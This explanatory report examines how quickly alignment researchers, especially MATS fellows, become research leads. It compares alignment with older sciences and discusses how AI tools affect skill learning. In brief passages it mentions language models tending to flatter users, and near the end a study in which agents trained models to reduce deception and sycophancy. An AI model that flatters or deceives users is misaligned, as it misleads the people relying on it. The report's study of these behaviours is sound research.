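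In the most detailed source, a 2024 survey, MATS received answers from 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023). Of these, 78% were doing alignment work, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. The response rate implies that about 85 alumni didn't answer, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of them were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. It is more likely to be below 78% than above it, because people who have left a field are usually less keen to fill in its surveys.

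The survey suggests that independence comes sooner than leadership. About 21 respondents were doing their own research between several months and two and a half years after their programme, but the published results don't show whether anyone worked for them. The clearest sign of leads is in the written answers, where one respondent reported spending nearly all their time on research, building a team at their own organisation and mentoring. Several others mentioned starting research organisations. Another respondent had been applying for years to any safety job that fitted their constraints, had found short grants too stressful, and was beginning to doubt that they would make a difference.

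MATS also followed up the people who continued into its extension in spring 2024. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. A third were doing independent research, 22% were taking a doctorate and 6% were at technical safety organisations, while 17% had not found a job by December 2024. The percentages fit a group of eighteen, in which 6% is one person. One member of the group had co-founded Decode Research and was presumably Bloom. Most had hoped to join a frontier laboratory, a company that builds the most capable models, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded.

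The figures in MATS's advertisements are more favourable. When MATS invited applications for its ninth programme in 2025, it said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the area that were still active. It didn't explain how it calculated either figure. In its next call, MATS dropped the cut-off and gave "about 80%" and "around 10%" for alumni in general. Its home page now also gives 80% for all alumni. The newer cohorts may have matched the older ones almost exactly, but it seems likelier that MATS reused the old figures.

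The 10% is the closest available figure for the share who become leads, but it could be too high or too low. It includes co-founders who handle operations or sell a product, and some of the start-ups work on security. It leaves out anyone who became a lead inside an existing organisation, as Marks did, and anyone whose start-up has closed.

After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that mentors thought 16% of the 56 fellows they evaluated, or nine people, could found a new safety research organisation within the next year. They thought 41% could get an offer from a company's safety team and 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference. These were forecasts of ability, and the mentors had picked the fellows themselves. On average, they rated fellows 8.1 out of 10 on whether they should get support to continue. The extension group drew on the same cohort, and its early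 results were much more modest. But five months is a short time in which to judge a one-year forecast, and many people who could found an organisation have good reasons not to.

Adding up fellowship programmes' intakes would also overstate the number of entrants, because some people do more than one fellowship. One person reviewed the profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, partly with AI tools, and found that 139 of them (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Among the 218 MATS fellows in the data, 33 had done a fellowship before MATS and 15 did one afterwards. The 33 may have entered the field before they started MATS, so a study that timed everyone from the start of MATS would make some of them look faster than they were.

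Roughly estimated from the same data, about 30 of the 647 (4.5%) worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. In 2024, only one respondent (1.4%) told MATS that they were working on AI capabilities. The two questions differ, and the nine programmes include some on policy and journalism, but the gap is what one would expect if people who had moved to other work tended not to answer.

Most of these people haven't had long to become leads. MATS says more than 527 researchers have trained with it since late 2021. If about 157 of them were in the first four programmes, about 70% started in the winter of 2023–24 or later, less than three years ago. Even if all of them eventually led research, many wouldn't be leads yet.

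### Fellows who became mentors

Another approach is to check which former fellows have returned as mentors. Mentors direct other researchers, so a fellow's return in that role leaves a dated record of leadership, which a promotion inside a company often doesn't.

Some mentors come close to the strict definition of a research lead. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a large group of mentors from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere who share applicants. Dozens of researchers pitch projects, the fellows spend about a week trying them out, and whoever pitched a project then makes the main decisions on it. That person has chosen a question and leads people working on it, though only for a few months and for perhaps an hour a week. In their main job, they may be working on somebody else's agenda. A few mentors don't work in alignment at all. MATS's listed mentors for autumn 2026 include an Oxford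 protein chemist and the head of a drug development company.

Public pages identify at least five people who have been both.

| Former fellow | Fellowship | First known mentoring for MATS | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Cloud | Summer 2024 | Winter 2024–25 | About 6 months |
| Jesse Hoogland | Winter 2022–23 | Winter 2023–24 | About 1 year |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Winter 2022–23 | Autumn 2025 at the latest | Under 3 years |
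| Nina Panickssery | Summer 2023 | 2026 at the latest | 3 years or less |
| Paul Riechers | Unknown | 2026 at the latest | Unknown |

Cloud returned the fastest, after six months, when Turner, the former grantee who had mentored him, took him on as a co-mentor in the next programme. He was supervising people by then, but he began by helping to run a group that Turner had already built, so he may not yet have been setting the agenda. Cloud also got a job at Anthropic and was lead author of the study in which one model picked up another's preference for owls.

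Hoogland was mentoring and already running Timaeus a year after his own fellowship. Panickssery joined Anthropic after her fellowship and has since mentored several groups of fellows, according to MATS, but the date of the first group isn't public.

Riechers's case shows why a proper count would take some work. MATS's *Paul Reichers* lists him among the alumni with his surname misspelled, but he appears among the mentors under the correct spelling, so an automated comparison of the two lists would miss him. He is also a lateral entrant who, according to MATS, has a doctorate in theoretical physics and spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore before co-founding Simplex, a safety research organisation.

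Five is a small number beside the 100 mentors MATS expected for summer 2026, but it is a minimum, because MATS doesn't seem to have published how many of its mentors were once fellows. The list of mentors also omits capable people whom MATS didn't choose. MATS accepted only some of the 87 people who applied to mentor in winter 2024–25. Others lead research without mentoring for MATS. Lisa Thiergart, a fellow of Turner's in winter 2022–23, became a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the date isn't public.

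Most of the outcomes Turner advertises to applicants are junior posts or further training, which gives an idea of what usually happens to fellows. His list of successful fellows includes Thiergart, Cloud, a fellow who accepted a job at Anthropic, another who accepted work with Redwood, and several more who went on to Anthropic's fellowship.

MATS's home page carries testimonials from thirteen former fellows, three of whom (Hobbhahn, Hoogland and Bloom) clearly direct alignment researchers. Panickssery would be a fourth if mentoring counts. Three more have founded or are building organisations outside alignment research, including Larsen's advocacy group, and the others mostly work for somebody else or on their own. The three who clearly direct researchers make up 23% of the thirteen. The share among all alumni is probably lower, because MATS picked these people to show what its fellows go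 on to do.

A very low estimate comes from dividing the leads with public records by the size of their cohorts. MATS had 31 fellows in Marks's cohort in summer 2022, 58 in the cohort of Hobbhahn, Hoogland and Thiergart that winter, and 63 in Bloom's a year later. That makes five known leads out of 152 fellows, or about 3%. (There were slightly fewer than 152 people, because some, like Larsen, attended twice.)

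The real figure must be higher unless every lead from those cohorts has a public profile that identifies them as one. Johannes Treutlein, for example, was a fellow in summer 2022, started a doctorate at CHAI, and has worked on alignment at Anthropic since 2024. It's unclear whether to count him, because no public source shows whether he has been directing colleagues for a year or is still several years from doing so. MATS claims that 10% co-founded something. That was never meant as a share of leads, but it is at least plausible as a rough one, since it falls between the 3% who are easy to find and the 23% whom MATS put on its home page.

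## How long older sciences take, and how fast they moved when young

Established sciences have decades of career records to compare alignment with. On the middle estimate, the nine alignment leads took about three years from entering the field to directing other researchers. American statistics show much longer times in older sciences, although part of the difference comes from what the statisticians count.

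### From a first degree to a first grant

The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics surveys people who earn doctorates. According to its *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*, scientists and engineers who earned doctorates in 2024 had finished their bachelor's degrees a median of 8.0 years earlier. The median time since starting the doctoral programme was 5.6 years, so people typically spent more than two years on something else first, such as a job or a separate master's degree.

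| Median years from bachelor's degree to doctorate | 1974 | 1994 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All science and engineering | 7.3 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 7.0 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| Computer and information sciences | Not available | 9.7 | 8.2 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 7.0 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Physical sciences | 6.6 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

The time from first degree to doctorate grew until the 1990s and has fallen since. Mathematicians now take as long as they did in 1974. In computer science, the closest of these fields to alignment, the time peaked at 10.0 years in 1999. The median computer scientist still takes longer to go from a first degree to a doctorate than Nanda or Hobbhahn took from a first degree to leading a team.

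In biomedical research, the usual sign of independence is a first R01, the standard National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant for a research project with its own principal investigator. It comes well after the doctorate. NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026) gives a median age of 42 for people who won their first R01 or a similar award in 2025. For those with a PhD it was 41, as it had been every year since 2021, and physicians were a few years older.

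American women who earned doctorates in 2022 were on average 31.7 years old, and men were 31.2, according to WIA Report's *Gender Gap in the Time It Takes to Earn a Doctoral Degree* (2024). That leaves roughly ten years between the doctorate and the first R01. This estimate is crude because it subtracts a mean for all subjects from a median for biomedicine, and most people who won grants in 2025 finished their doctorates long before 2022. But the age at doctorate has been fairly steady. Hoffer and Welch, of the social research organisation NORC, found a median of 31.8 in science and engineering in 2003.

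Those ten years usually include one or more postdocs and the first few years of a faculty post, but the figures don't show how the time divides. *The Effect of Gender in the Publication Patterns in Mathematics* assumes, as a rule of thumb, that mathematicians are postdocs five years after their first paper and have a permanent professorial post five years after that. This timeline counts from the first publication, much as the count of years since entry does.

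A new assistant professor can usually take on students with university money before winning a first R01, so 41 overstates the age at which biomedical scientists start directing other people, perhaps by several years.

The age at first R01 rose substantially in the 1990s and 2000s, then levelled off. Doctorates in the biological sciences were getting shorter for most of that time, so most of the extra delay must have come after the degree.

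### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, argued that scientific progress makes newcomers slower to start. Each discovery adds to what the next generation has to study, and people learn at a limited speed. Newcomers can study for longer, which leaves them fewer years for research, or learn a narrower area, which means they need colleagues who know the rest. In Jones's example, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the microprocessor's architecture but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin, who did.

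Jones put the argument into a mathematical model. If a field's knowledge has depth D and a researcher learns a share b of it, the education required is (b × D)^ε, where ε is a positive number that controls how fast the requirement rises. A team has to cover the whole field, so it needs 1/b people, rounded up. Suppose each researcher knows half the field, so teams have two members. If the depth doubles and newcomers study no more than their predecessors did, each learns only a quarter of the field and a team needs four people. In the full model, newcomers study more and specialise more if knowledge deepens fast enough.

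He tested this on about 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The patent office doesn't publish inventors' ages, so he looked up names and zip codes on a public website of birthdays and found a unique match for about 56,000 inventors, a quarter of those he tried. They weren't a random sample, though adjusting for the differences he could observe changed the results little.

The average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33. Inventors working alone became about 6% less likely each decade to change technical field between one patent and the next. Among people who first appeared in the data after 1985 and were between 25 and 35 at the time, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years a decade. All three trends are in the direction Jones expected, but at that rate forty years of progress would delay a first invention by less than three years, far too little to account for a ten-year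 wait between doctorate and grant.

Comparing different fields gave a more awkward result. Jones measured how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Inventors in deeper areas worked in larger teams and changed field less often, but they hardly started any later. In 31 of 36 technical categories, the average age at first patent was 29, and furniture makers began at about the same age as people working on nuclear technology. (Counting only those aged 25 to 35 limits how far the averages can differ, but Jones found the same thing with other age ranges.)

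His explanation is that people choose their field. A field with less to learn attracts more newcomers, who crowd each other until it is no better a choice than a field with more to learn. In the model, people end up putting the same effort into learning in every field, so those in fields with less to learn end up learning a larger share of what is known there.

If that holds for alignment, the newness of the field should lead researchers to work as generalists in small teams but have little effect on how soon they start. Most safety organisations are very small, though the simpler explanation is that most are also very new.

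The burden of knowledge also doesn't easily explain why doctorates have become shorter since 1994, even though scientists have learned a great deal in that time. The extra learning may have moved into postdocs, since Jones cites evidence that they became more common in the life sciences from the 1960s onwards. But people also do postdocs because there aren't enough permanent posts, so it can be hard to tell whether a postdoc is still learning or waiting for a post.

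### Scientists who never lead

When research needs larger teams, more people work under each leader. Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh measured this change in three disciplines in *Changing demographics of scientific careers* (2018), tracking more than 100,000 careers over fifty years through Web of Science, a database of published papers. For each group of scientists who started at about the same time, they calculated how long it took half to stop publishing and how many never led a paper.

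Half of the scientists who started in the 1960s had left after 35 years, but by the 2010s half had left after only five. The share who spent their whole career as supporting authors rose from 25% to 60%. AdjunctNation's *New Study* describes these supporting authors as a growing temporary workforce of laboratory technicians, research associates and postdocs.

The two trends overlap, because someone who leaves after five years has had little time to be lead author of a paper. Scientists who move to a company may also stop publishing without giving up research. But many doctoral students become lead author of a paper while still working on a supervisor's questions, so if 60% of recent scientists never did even that, the share who never directed a team must be higher still. There's no equivalent count of team leaders, so we can't say whether the plausibly 10% or so of MATS fellows who become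 leads is a low share by the standards of older sciences.

*Stability and Longevity in the Publication Careers of U.S. Doctorate Recipients* found that the share of people with doctorates who published fell in astrophysics, economics and psychology, held fairly steady in chemistry and rose in genetics.

Some scientists stay in supporting roles for a long time. Menard and Shinton (2022), in *The career paths of researchers in long-term employment on short-term contracts*, cite an estimate that a third of researchers at British universities have been on temporary contracts for more than ten years. They interviewed some of these researchers at one university and found one group still trying to follow the traditional academic path. Someone in that group has ten years of experience and may still not be allowed to choose a research question.

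American universities awarded 65% more science and engineering doctorates in 2024 than in 2004, according to NCSES. The number of faculty posts has grown more slowly.

### Physics in the 1920s

In some periods, scientists have done important work much younger. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, calculated how old 525 Nobel laureates were when they did their prize-winning work, covering every prize in physics, chemistry and medicine up to 2008.

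| Mean age at prize-winning work | Work done before 1905 | Work done after 1985 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 | 37.2 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 | 40.2 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 | 39.9 |

A separate collection, *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates*, gives similar averages of 37.9, 41.0 and 41.6. In Jones and Weinberg's data, the period in which somebody worked explains about five times as much of the variation in age as whether they worked in physics, chemistry or medicine.

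The age at which prize-winning physicists did their crucial work fell before it rose. The share who did it by age 30 peaked at about 31% in 1923. The share who did it by 40 peaked at 78% in 1934 and had fallen to 19% by 2000. Jones and Weinberg estimated these peaks by fitting smooth curves. The 1923 date is very uncertain and could lie anywhere between 1905 and 1942.

The years when physicists did prize-winning work young roughly match the development of quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at very small scales, mainly between 1900 and 1927. Werner Heisenberg published his first version of the theory in 1925, when he was 23. Wolfgang Pauli and Paul Dirac did their prize-winning work at 25 and 26.

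During the change, physics turned towards theory and relied less on old knowledge. Theory accounted for 46% of prize-winning physics at its peak in the early 1930s. Over the whole century and all three sciences, theorists did their best work about 4.4 years younger than experimenters. Jones and Weinberg looked at the 100 most-cited papers of each year and found that physics papers' reliance on recent work peaked in about 1935. Individual physicists had also started citing newer papers than they used to, so the arrival of younger people can't be the only reason for the shift towards newer work.

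Laureates also finished their training younger in those years, and each extra year of age at the highest degree was associated with doing the prize-winning work about 0.3 years later. Jones and Weinberg say they haven't established cause and effect.

Nobel laureates are a tiny and exceptional group, and making a discovery doesn't put anyone in charge of a team. Heisenberg was still an assistant when he made his. But in 1927, four years after his doctorate, he became a professor at Leipzig and began directing his own students, which is about as fast as the alignment leads became independent.

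### What the young physicists had already learned

Quantum mechanics may be a poor precedent for alignment, because the people who created it were trained in a mature science. Heisenberg took his doctorate under Arnold Sommerfeld and then worked for Max Born, both established professors. His teachers had well-developed mathematics and decades of measurements that the old theory couldn't explain, and they could tell good work from bad. Newcomers to alignment have much less of this to draw on. On this view, the 1920s show only that young people can do brilliant work in an old science when its existing theory fails.

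The point about training is largely right. Nearly all the laureates had doctorates, and in the early twentieth century most finished them by 25. This history gives no evidence that a young field can do without such training.

But the early quantum physicists didn't need to master everything their teachers knew. Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral exams at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism, and he produced his two great results within the next four years. Kellogg School of Management (2011) quotes Weinberg's view that these physicists' preference for recent papers suggests that older scientists had no advantage. In Live Science's *The Stroke of Genius Strikes Later in Modern Life*, Weinberg went further and suggested that the young may have done better partly because they had never learned the older theory. That is speculation, but it fits Jones's suggestion that a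 scientific revolution can reduce the burden of knowledge by making some of it obsolete.

So the physicists seem to have kept the mathematics and research habits of the old science and left behind much of its theory. People can bring the same things to alignment, as Marks did from number theory. But newcomers to alignment find it harder to tell when they are wrong, because the field has fewer agreed measurements to test ideas against. Most alignment research is also experimental now, and experimental physicists generally did their best work later in life than theorists. However, the age at which they did their best work fell and then rose in both groups, so a young experimental field might still favour the young to some extent.

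### Molecular biology and circadian clocks

Molecular biology was another young field in the early 1950s, when researchers were beginning to explain heredity through the structure of molecules. James Watson earned his first degree in 1947 and his doctorate in 1950. He was 25 when he and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, and he joined the Harvard faculty in 1956, nine years after his first degree.

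Crick graduated in physics in 1937, worked on naval mines during the war, and switched to biology in 1947. He was 36 and had not yet finished his doctorate when the DNA paper came out, six years after he entered biology and sixteen years after his first degree.

Neither Watson nor Crick was independent in 1953, by the strict definition. Lawrence Bragg, who ran their laboratory in Cambridge, had told them to stop working on DNA after their first model failed, and they resumed it in earnest only once he agreed. Watson took nine years to go from his degree to a faculty post, which is quick by today's standards but slower than Hobbhahn's five. Both men are famous, so their careers show what was possible in a young field rather than what usually happened.

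*TeamTree analysis* covers everyone who published on circadian clocks, the internal daily rhythms of living things, so it helps show the usual career in a growing field. The number of authors grew strongly, and a few published for nearly fifty years, but the large majority published in only one year, usually a single paper. Established authors were mostly connected to others in the field as teachers, students or co-authors, while newcomers often had no such connections. Mentors may have helped people stay, or people who stayed may have had longer to form connections.

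### How much experience a growing field can have

A field that grows quickly is short of experienced people, even if nobody leaves. If a field has N people today and has grown by a fraction r every year, it had N/(1 + r)^t people t years ago. If they all stayed, the share of people with at least t years in the field is (1 + r)^−t.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives the latest published estimate of r for alignment. It fitted a curve to the estimated number of people in technical safety from 2010 to 2025 and got 21% a year. The number of organisations grew by 24% a year. Growth has probably been faster recently. The number of people has doubled since 2022, which works out at 26% a year, and a model fitted to the 2022 data had predicted only 484 people for 2025. Kidd's figure of 25% lies between the 21% and 26% rates.

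These head counts leave out people such as academics who don't label their work as safety. If the number of those academics has grown faster than the number of people counted, as it may well have, then the 21% growth rate is too low.

The number of AI safety papers has grown much faster than the number of people in the field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 AI safety papers at major conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, roughly doubling every year. Between 2023 and 2024 alone, the count rose from 160 to 580. Many of the authors probably also work on other things, and some would have written similar papers earlier under another label, so the paper count isn't a good estimate of how fast the workforce has grown.

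Growth in US doctorates gives a comparison rate for the older sciences. The number awarded has grown by an average of 3.0% a year since 1958, according to NCSES, and a workforce fed by steady growth of that kind would eventually grow at about the same rate.

| Annual growth | In the field 3 years or more | 5 years or more | 10 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (US doctorates since 1958) | 92% | 86% | 74% |
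| 21% (technical AI safety, 2010–2025) | 56% | 39% | 15% |
| 26% (technical AI safety, 2022–2025) | 50% | 31% | 10% |

At 21% annual growth, someone with three years in alignment has been there longer than 44% of their colleagues, compared with only 8% in a field growing 3% a year. Ten years' experience would put them among the most experienced 15% in alignment but would be unremarkable in the slower-growing field.

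Some people leave, however. If half of those who were in each field five years ago have since left, in line with the attrition Milojević and colleagues found for recent scientists, the share with five or more years' experience falls from 39% to about 19% in alignment and from 86% to 43% in the slower field. The ratio between the two fields stays the same. Alignment's share would be even lower if its people left faster than others, but nobody has good figures on that.

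The formula leaves out the research experience that lateral entrants bring with them. A fast-growing field can recruit them to get experience it hasn't had time to produce itself. But machine learning, the nearest field to recruit from, is also young. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the number of people publishing in five areas of AI rose from 2015 and peaked by 2023. A large share of the machine-learning researchers who might move into alignment will therefore have been in machine learning for less than ten years.

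### Why people lead sooner in a young field

People in a young field might become research leads early because there is less to learn, because there are more vacancies, or because the bar for counting as senior is lower. These explanations can all be true, but they predict different things, and the older sciences give a partial test of each.

People should be able to do important work sooner when there is less to learn, and physicists in the 1920s and 1930s did. But in patent data, inventors in shallow fields started at almost exactly the same age as inventors in deep ones. The two findings may be compatible, because Jones compared fields that had existed side by side long enough for people to choose between them, while quantum mechanics arrived suddenly and made some of the older physicists' knowledge less useful. Alignment may have had a similar moment when researchers switched to studying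 large language models, which few people had worked with before. However, having little to learn explains early discoveries better than early promotion, because someone still has to decide to put a 23-year-old in charge of others.

Vacancies explain that more directly. If teams stay the same size, a field growing by 21% a year needs 21% more leads each year, plus replacements for those who leave. Most of the people it can choose from are recent arrivals. A field growing by 3% has far fewer openings and many more experienced candidates for each one.

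Biomedical research recently had a shortage of openings, which gives a rough test of whether scarcity makes researchers become independent later. NIH made 2,526 first-time R01-type awards in 2022 and 1,735 in 2025, a fall of 31%. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the success rate for people within ten years of their degree fell from 26% to 19% in one year, partly because more people applied and partly because the government required NIH to pay for several years of a grant at once. Yet the median age of first-time winners was 42 in both 2022 and 2025.

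So a sudden shortage reduced the number of people who became independent without raising the age of those who did. People who missed out in 2025 may succeed later, at 45 or 46, and raise the median age then. If they leave instead, the statistics on winners will never include them. Either way, the winners' median age has the same survivor bias as the three-year figure for alignment leads.

The same kind of data can show whether the bar for seniority matters, because NIH runs several awards that it counts as equivalent to a first R01. R01 recipients had a median age of 43. The DP2, meant for people earlier in their careers, had a median age of 37 or 38. The DP5, which lets a few people skip the postdoc, had a median age between 33 and 36, depending on the year. The recipients are all biomedical scientists with broadly the same knowledge of medicine, but the funder's choice of whom to consider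 moves the typical age by up to ten years.

Some of that comes from selection, since only a dozen or so people a year get a DP5 and they are presumably exceptional. Still, it shows that some scientists in their early thirties can run a project in an old field when the rules allow it, so the long wait for an R01 can't be due entirely to the time people need to become capable.

The fields also define seniority differently. NIH (2026) classes people as early-stage investigators for up to ten years after their final degree or clinical training, provided they haven't yet won a large grant. By that standard, Marks and Hobbhahn, who both finished their doctorates in 2023 and each already lead a team or an organisation, could still be early-stage investigators in 2033. Alignment employers have to accept less experience to fill lead roles, because only about 15% of the field has ten years' experience.

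A lower bar would matter most if the people who cleared it were worse at the job. The physicists of the 1920s are somewhat reassuring about the exceptional cases, because the youngest of them did some of the best work of the century. We know less about ordinary young team leaders in any science. Part of the gap in the statistics also comes from comparing different milestones, since directing two or three people comes long before winning a major grant. A fairer comparison would use the year each biomedical scientist took on a first student, but NIH doesn't publish that.

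## How research taste is learned, and what AI tools change

Employers can decide how much experience a lead needs, but the lead still has to choose questions worth a team's time. Neel Nanda thinks researchers learn to do this last because it takes so long to find out whether they chose well.

### How soon mistakes show

Speaking to 80,000 Hours in 2025, Nanda compared a new researcher to a neural network in training. Both need many good examples before their predictions improve, and a researcher gets an example only after finding out whether a guess was right. A bug usually shows up within minutes or hours, a badly designed experiment after days or weeks, and a badly chosen project after months.

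The table converts his estimates into a rough number of lessons a year, based on 240 eight-hour working days and one attempt at a time. The times in the third column are guesses within his ranges.

| Skill | Wait for feedback, according to Nanda | Assumed wait | Lessons in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code that works | Minutes or hours | 2 hours | 960 |
| Designing an experiment | Days to weeks | 1 week | 48 |
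| Choosing a direction within a project | Weeks, maybe months | 1 month | 12 |
| Choosing a project | Months | 3 to 12 months | 1 to 4 |

A beginner therefore gets hundreds of chances to improve at coding for each chance to improve at choosing projects. Nanda tells beginners not to worry about research taste, which he calls "a massive pain" to learn, until they have the skills that are quicker to learn. Some taste can develop within the first year, because it also covers smaller decisions such as how to design an experiment, but the part a lead relies on most develops slowest.

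A project also gives little feedback in its early stages. In interpretability, Nanda says, researchers often spend more than half of a project exploring, or working out what might be true before they have a hypothesis to test. Beginners don't expect this, so some feel they are failing and others commit too early to the first interesting result. He suggests they ask themselves every day or two whether they have learned anything, and consider changing tools if they haven't. This gives them quick feedback while the project's outcome is still months away.

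### Ten projects

Suppose someone has to see ten projects through before they can choose projects well. Ten is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured how many it takes. Done one after another, ten three-month projects take two and a half years, and ten year-long projects take ten years. None of the nine leads took more than eight years from entry to directing others, so none of them can have finished ten year-long alignment projects in sequence before directing others.

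Running several projects at once shortens the wait.

| Length of each project | One at a time | Two at once | Four at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | 9 months |
| 6 months | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 12 months | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |

Somebody who does all the work can't keep four projects going without slowing them down, but a supervisor can. Nanda takes on eight MATS fellows about every six months, puts them in pairs and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. That comes to six hours a week for four projects, and over a year he sees how eight projects turn out. He often doesn't read the fellows' code. He contributes mainly prioritisation and taste, which cost him little time and which the fellows would find hard to supply themselves. (When he spoke he had about 16 fellows, because he finds it hard to make people move on, so the real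 load was heavier.)

Early mentoring is therefore a quick way to both develop and use research taste. But a new supervisor who chooses badly wastes the fellows' time as well as their own.

A beginner can rely on a mentor's judgement instead of testing every idea. Suppose a fellow brings six ideas to a meeting and the mentor explains why five of them won't work. Testing those five in three-month projects would have taken fifteen months. The fellow will learn more by guessing the mentor's answers first and then finding out why they differed. But the mentor may share the wrong assumptions of others in a young field. For people without a mentor, Nanda recommends unambitious projects that they can drop if they go badly, such as a small improvement on a published paper.

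Small projects may not teach researchers to choose an agenda that will occupy a team for years. A three-month project usually belongs to an agenda that someone has already judged worthwhile, so choosing ten good projects shows only that a person can pick questions within an agenda. It takes longer to learn whether the agenda itself was a good choice, which often depends on whether its methods still work on larger models and whether other researchers build on them. Joseph Bloom's bet on small models, for example, looked weak only after others had made fast progress on language models.

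If it takes three years to find out whether an agenda works, trying ten in sequence would take thirty, so hardly anyone can learn to choose agendas by repetition. Someone who becomes a lead three years after entering alignment has worked on at most one agenda long enough to see how it turned out. They probably learned what they know about choosing agendas from mentors, from watching other groups, or from earlier work in another science.

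### What AI tools do for a beginner

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that anyone trying to enter a field without using language models was making a mistake. In 2025 he thought the models were poor at expert work but good at junior-level work, which is enough to help a newcomer. He prefers to have a model set exercises on a paper instead of summarising it, or to write his own summary and ask the model what he missed. Because models tend to flatter, he tells them that somebody else wrote the text and wants harsh criticism.

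He makes an exception for people who are learning to code. He says they should use a model only as a tutor, because otherwise they won't understand what they have written.

In 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS Research heard that senior engineers were far more effective with AI tools than junior ones. Senior engineers noticed when a model had designed a program badly and told it how to do better, while juniors often accepted whatever it produced and ended up with tangled code that someone had to rewrite.

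These were impressions, and trials of narrow tasks suggest the opposite. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, reports that AI seems to reduce differences in skill on small, well-defined programming tasks. Both findings can be true if what matters is whether the user can check the answer. A novice can run a small program to see whether the model succeeded, but bad design in a large one may cause no trouble for months. The review also describes students with weak mathematics who struggled to tell a plausible wrong answer from a right one.

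Another experiment, *Echoes of AI* (2025), found that AI help made it easier for programmers to get started with unfamiliar tools. But the people who later had to extend AI-assisted code were probably at a modest disadvantage, though this estimate was very uncertain.

### Faster work and weaker learning

A future lead also needs to learn from the work, and several recent studies have tested people without AI after they had worked with it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 programming students who used ChatGPT with 26 who didn't. The ChatGPT users averaged 0.89 on the coding tasks, against 0.69 for the others, and finished one task in about half the time. But they did worse on a quiz about the work, both immediately afterward and 48 hours later, when 41% of them couldn't recall a single line of the code, compared with 4% of the other group.

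AI tools may not even make professionals faster. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, who randomly gave some software engineers AI help while they learned a new programming library. Those with help scored 17% lower on a later quiz and were not significantly faster. Engineers who used the AI to understand the code learned more than those who had it do the work. But the engineers chose how to use it, so the first group may have learned more because they were more motivated.

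The same summary covers trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants in total. AI help improved their performance while they had it, but afterwards they did about 0.42 standard deviations worse without it. Most of the harm was among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the help may not have caused the difference. But participants' results with AI also overstated what they could do alone afterwards, which matters to anyone choosing fellows or promoting staff based on their output.

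Some of the evidence is neutral or positive. Fan and colleagues, whose study is also covered in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, found that ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on how much people learned. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of randomised trials, includes one in which the ChatGPT group scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on a skill test taken without help.

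How people use the tools seems to matter a good deal. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), some novices had to explain the AI's code before they could use it. The explanations took about 14 minutes, but the AI's speed at writing code made up for most of that time, and the novices still understood their programs. A mentor could easily ask fellows to do the same.

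*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Signs that AI was replacing practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among users linked to the teams for two elite contests. The study was observational, and people good enough for those teams may already have been better at using AI.

These studies mostly measured coding, puzzles and coursework, and none tested whether people chose better research projects. If agents are going to write most research code, losing some coding skill may not matter much to a future lead. Losing research judgement in the same way would be more serious. A beginner who does whichever project a model recommends hasn't made their own choice, so they can't use the outcome to correct their judgement.

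### Where agents already do well

Nanda's ordering of skills also fits fairly well with what AI agents can take over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents to reduce ten kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again.

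The scores came from three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for each behaviour. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed, (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline). A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The agents' target was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is 0 if a method closes none of the gap on even one benchmark. For example, fractions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0.

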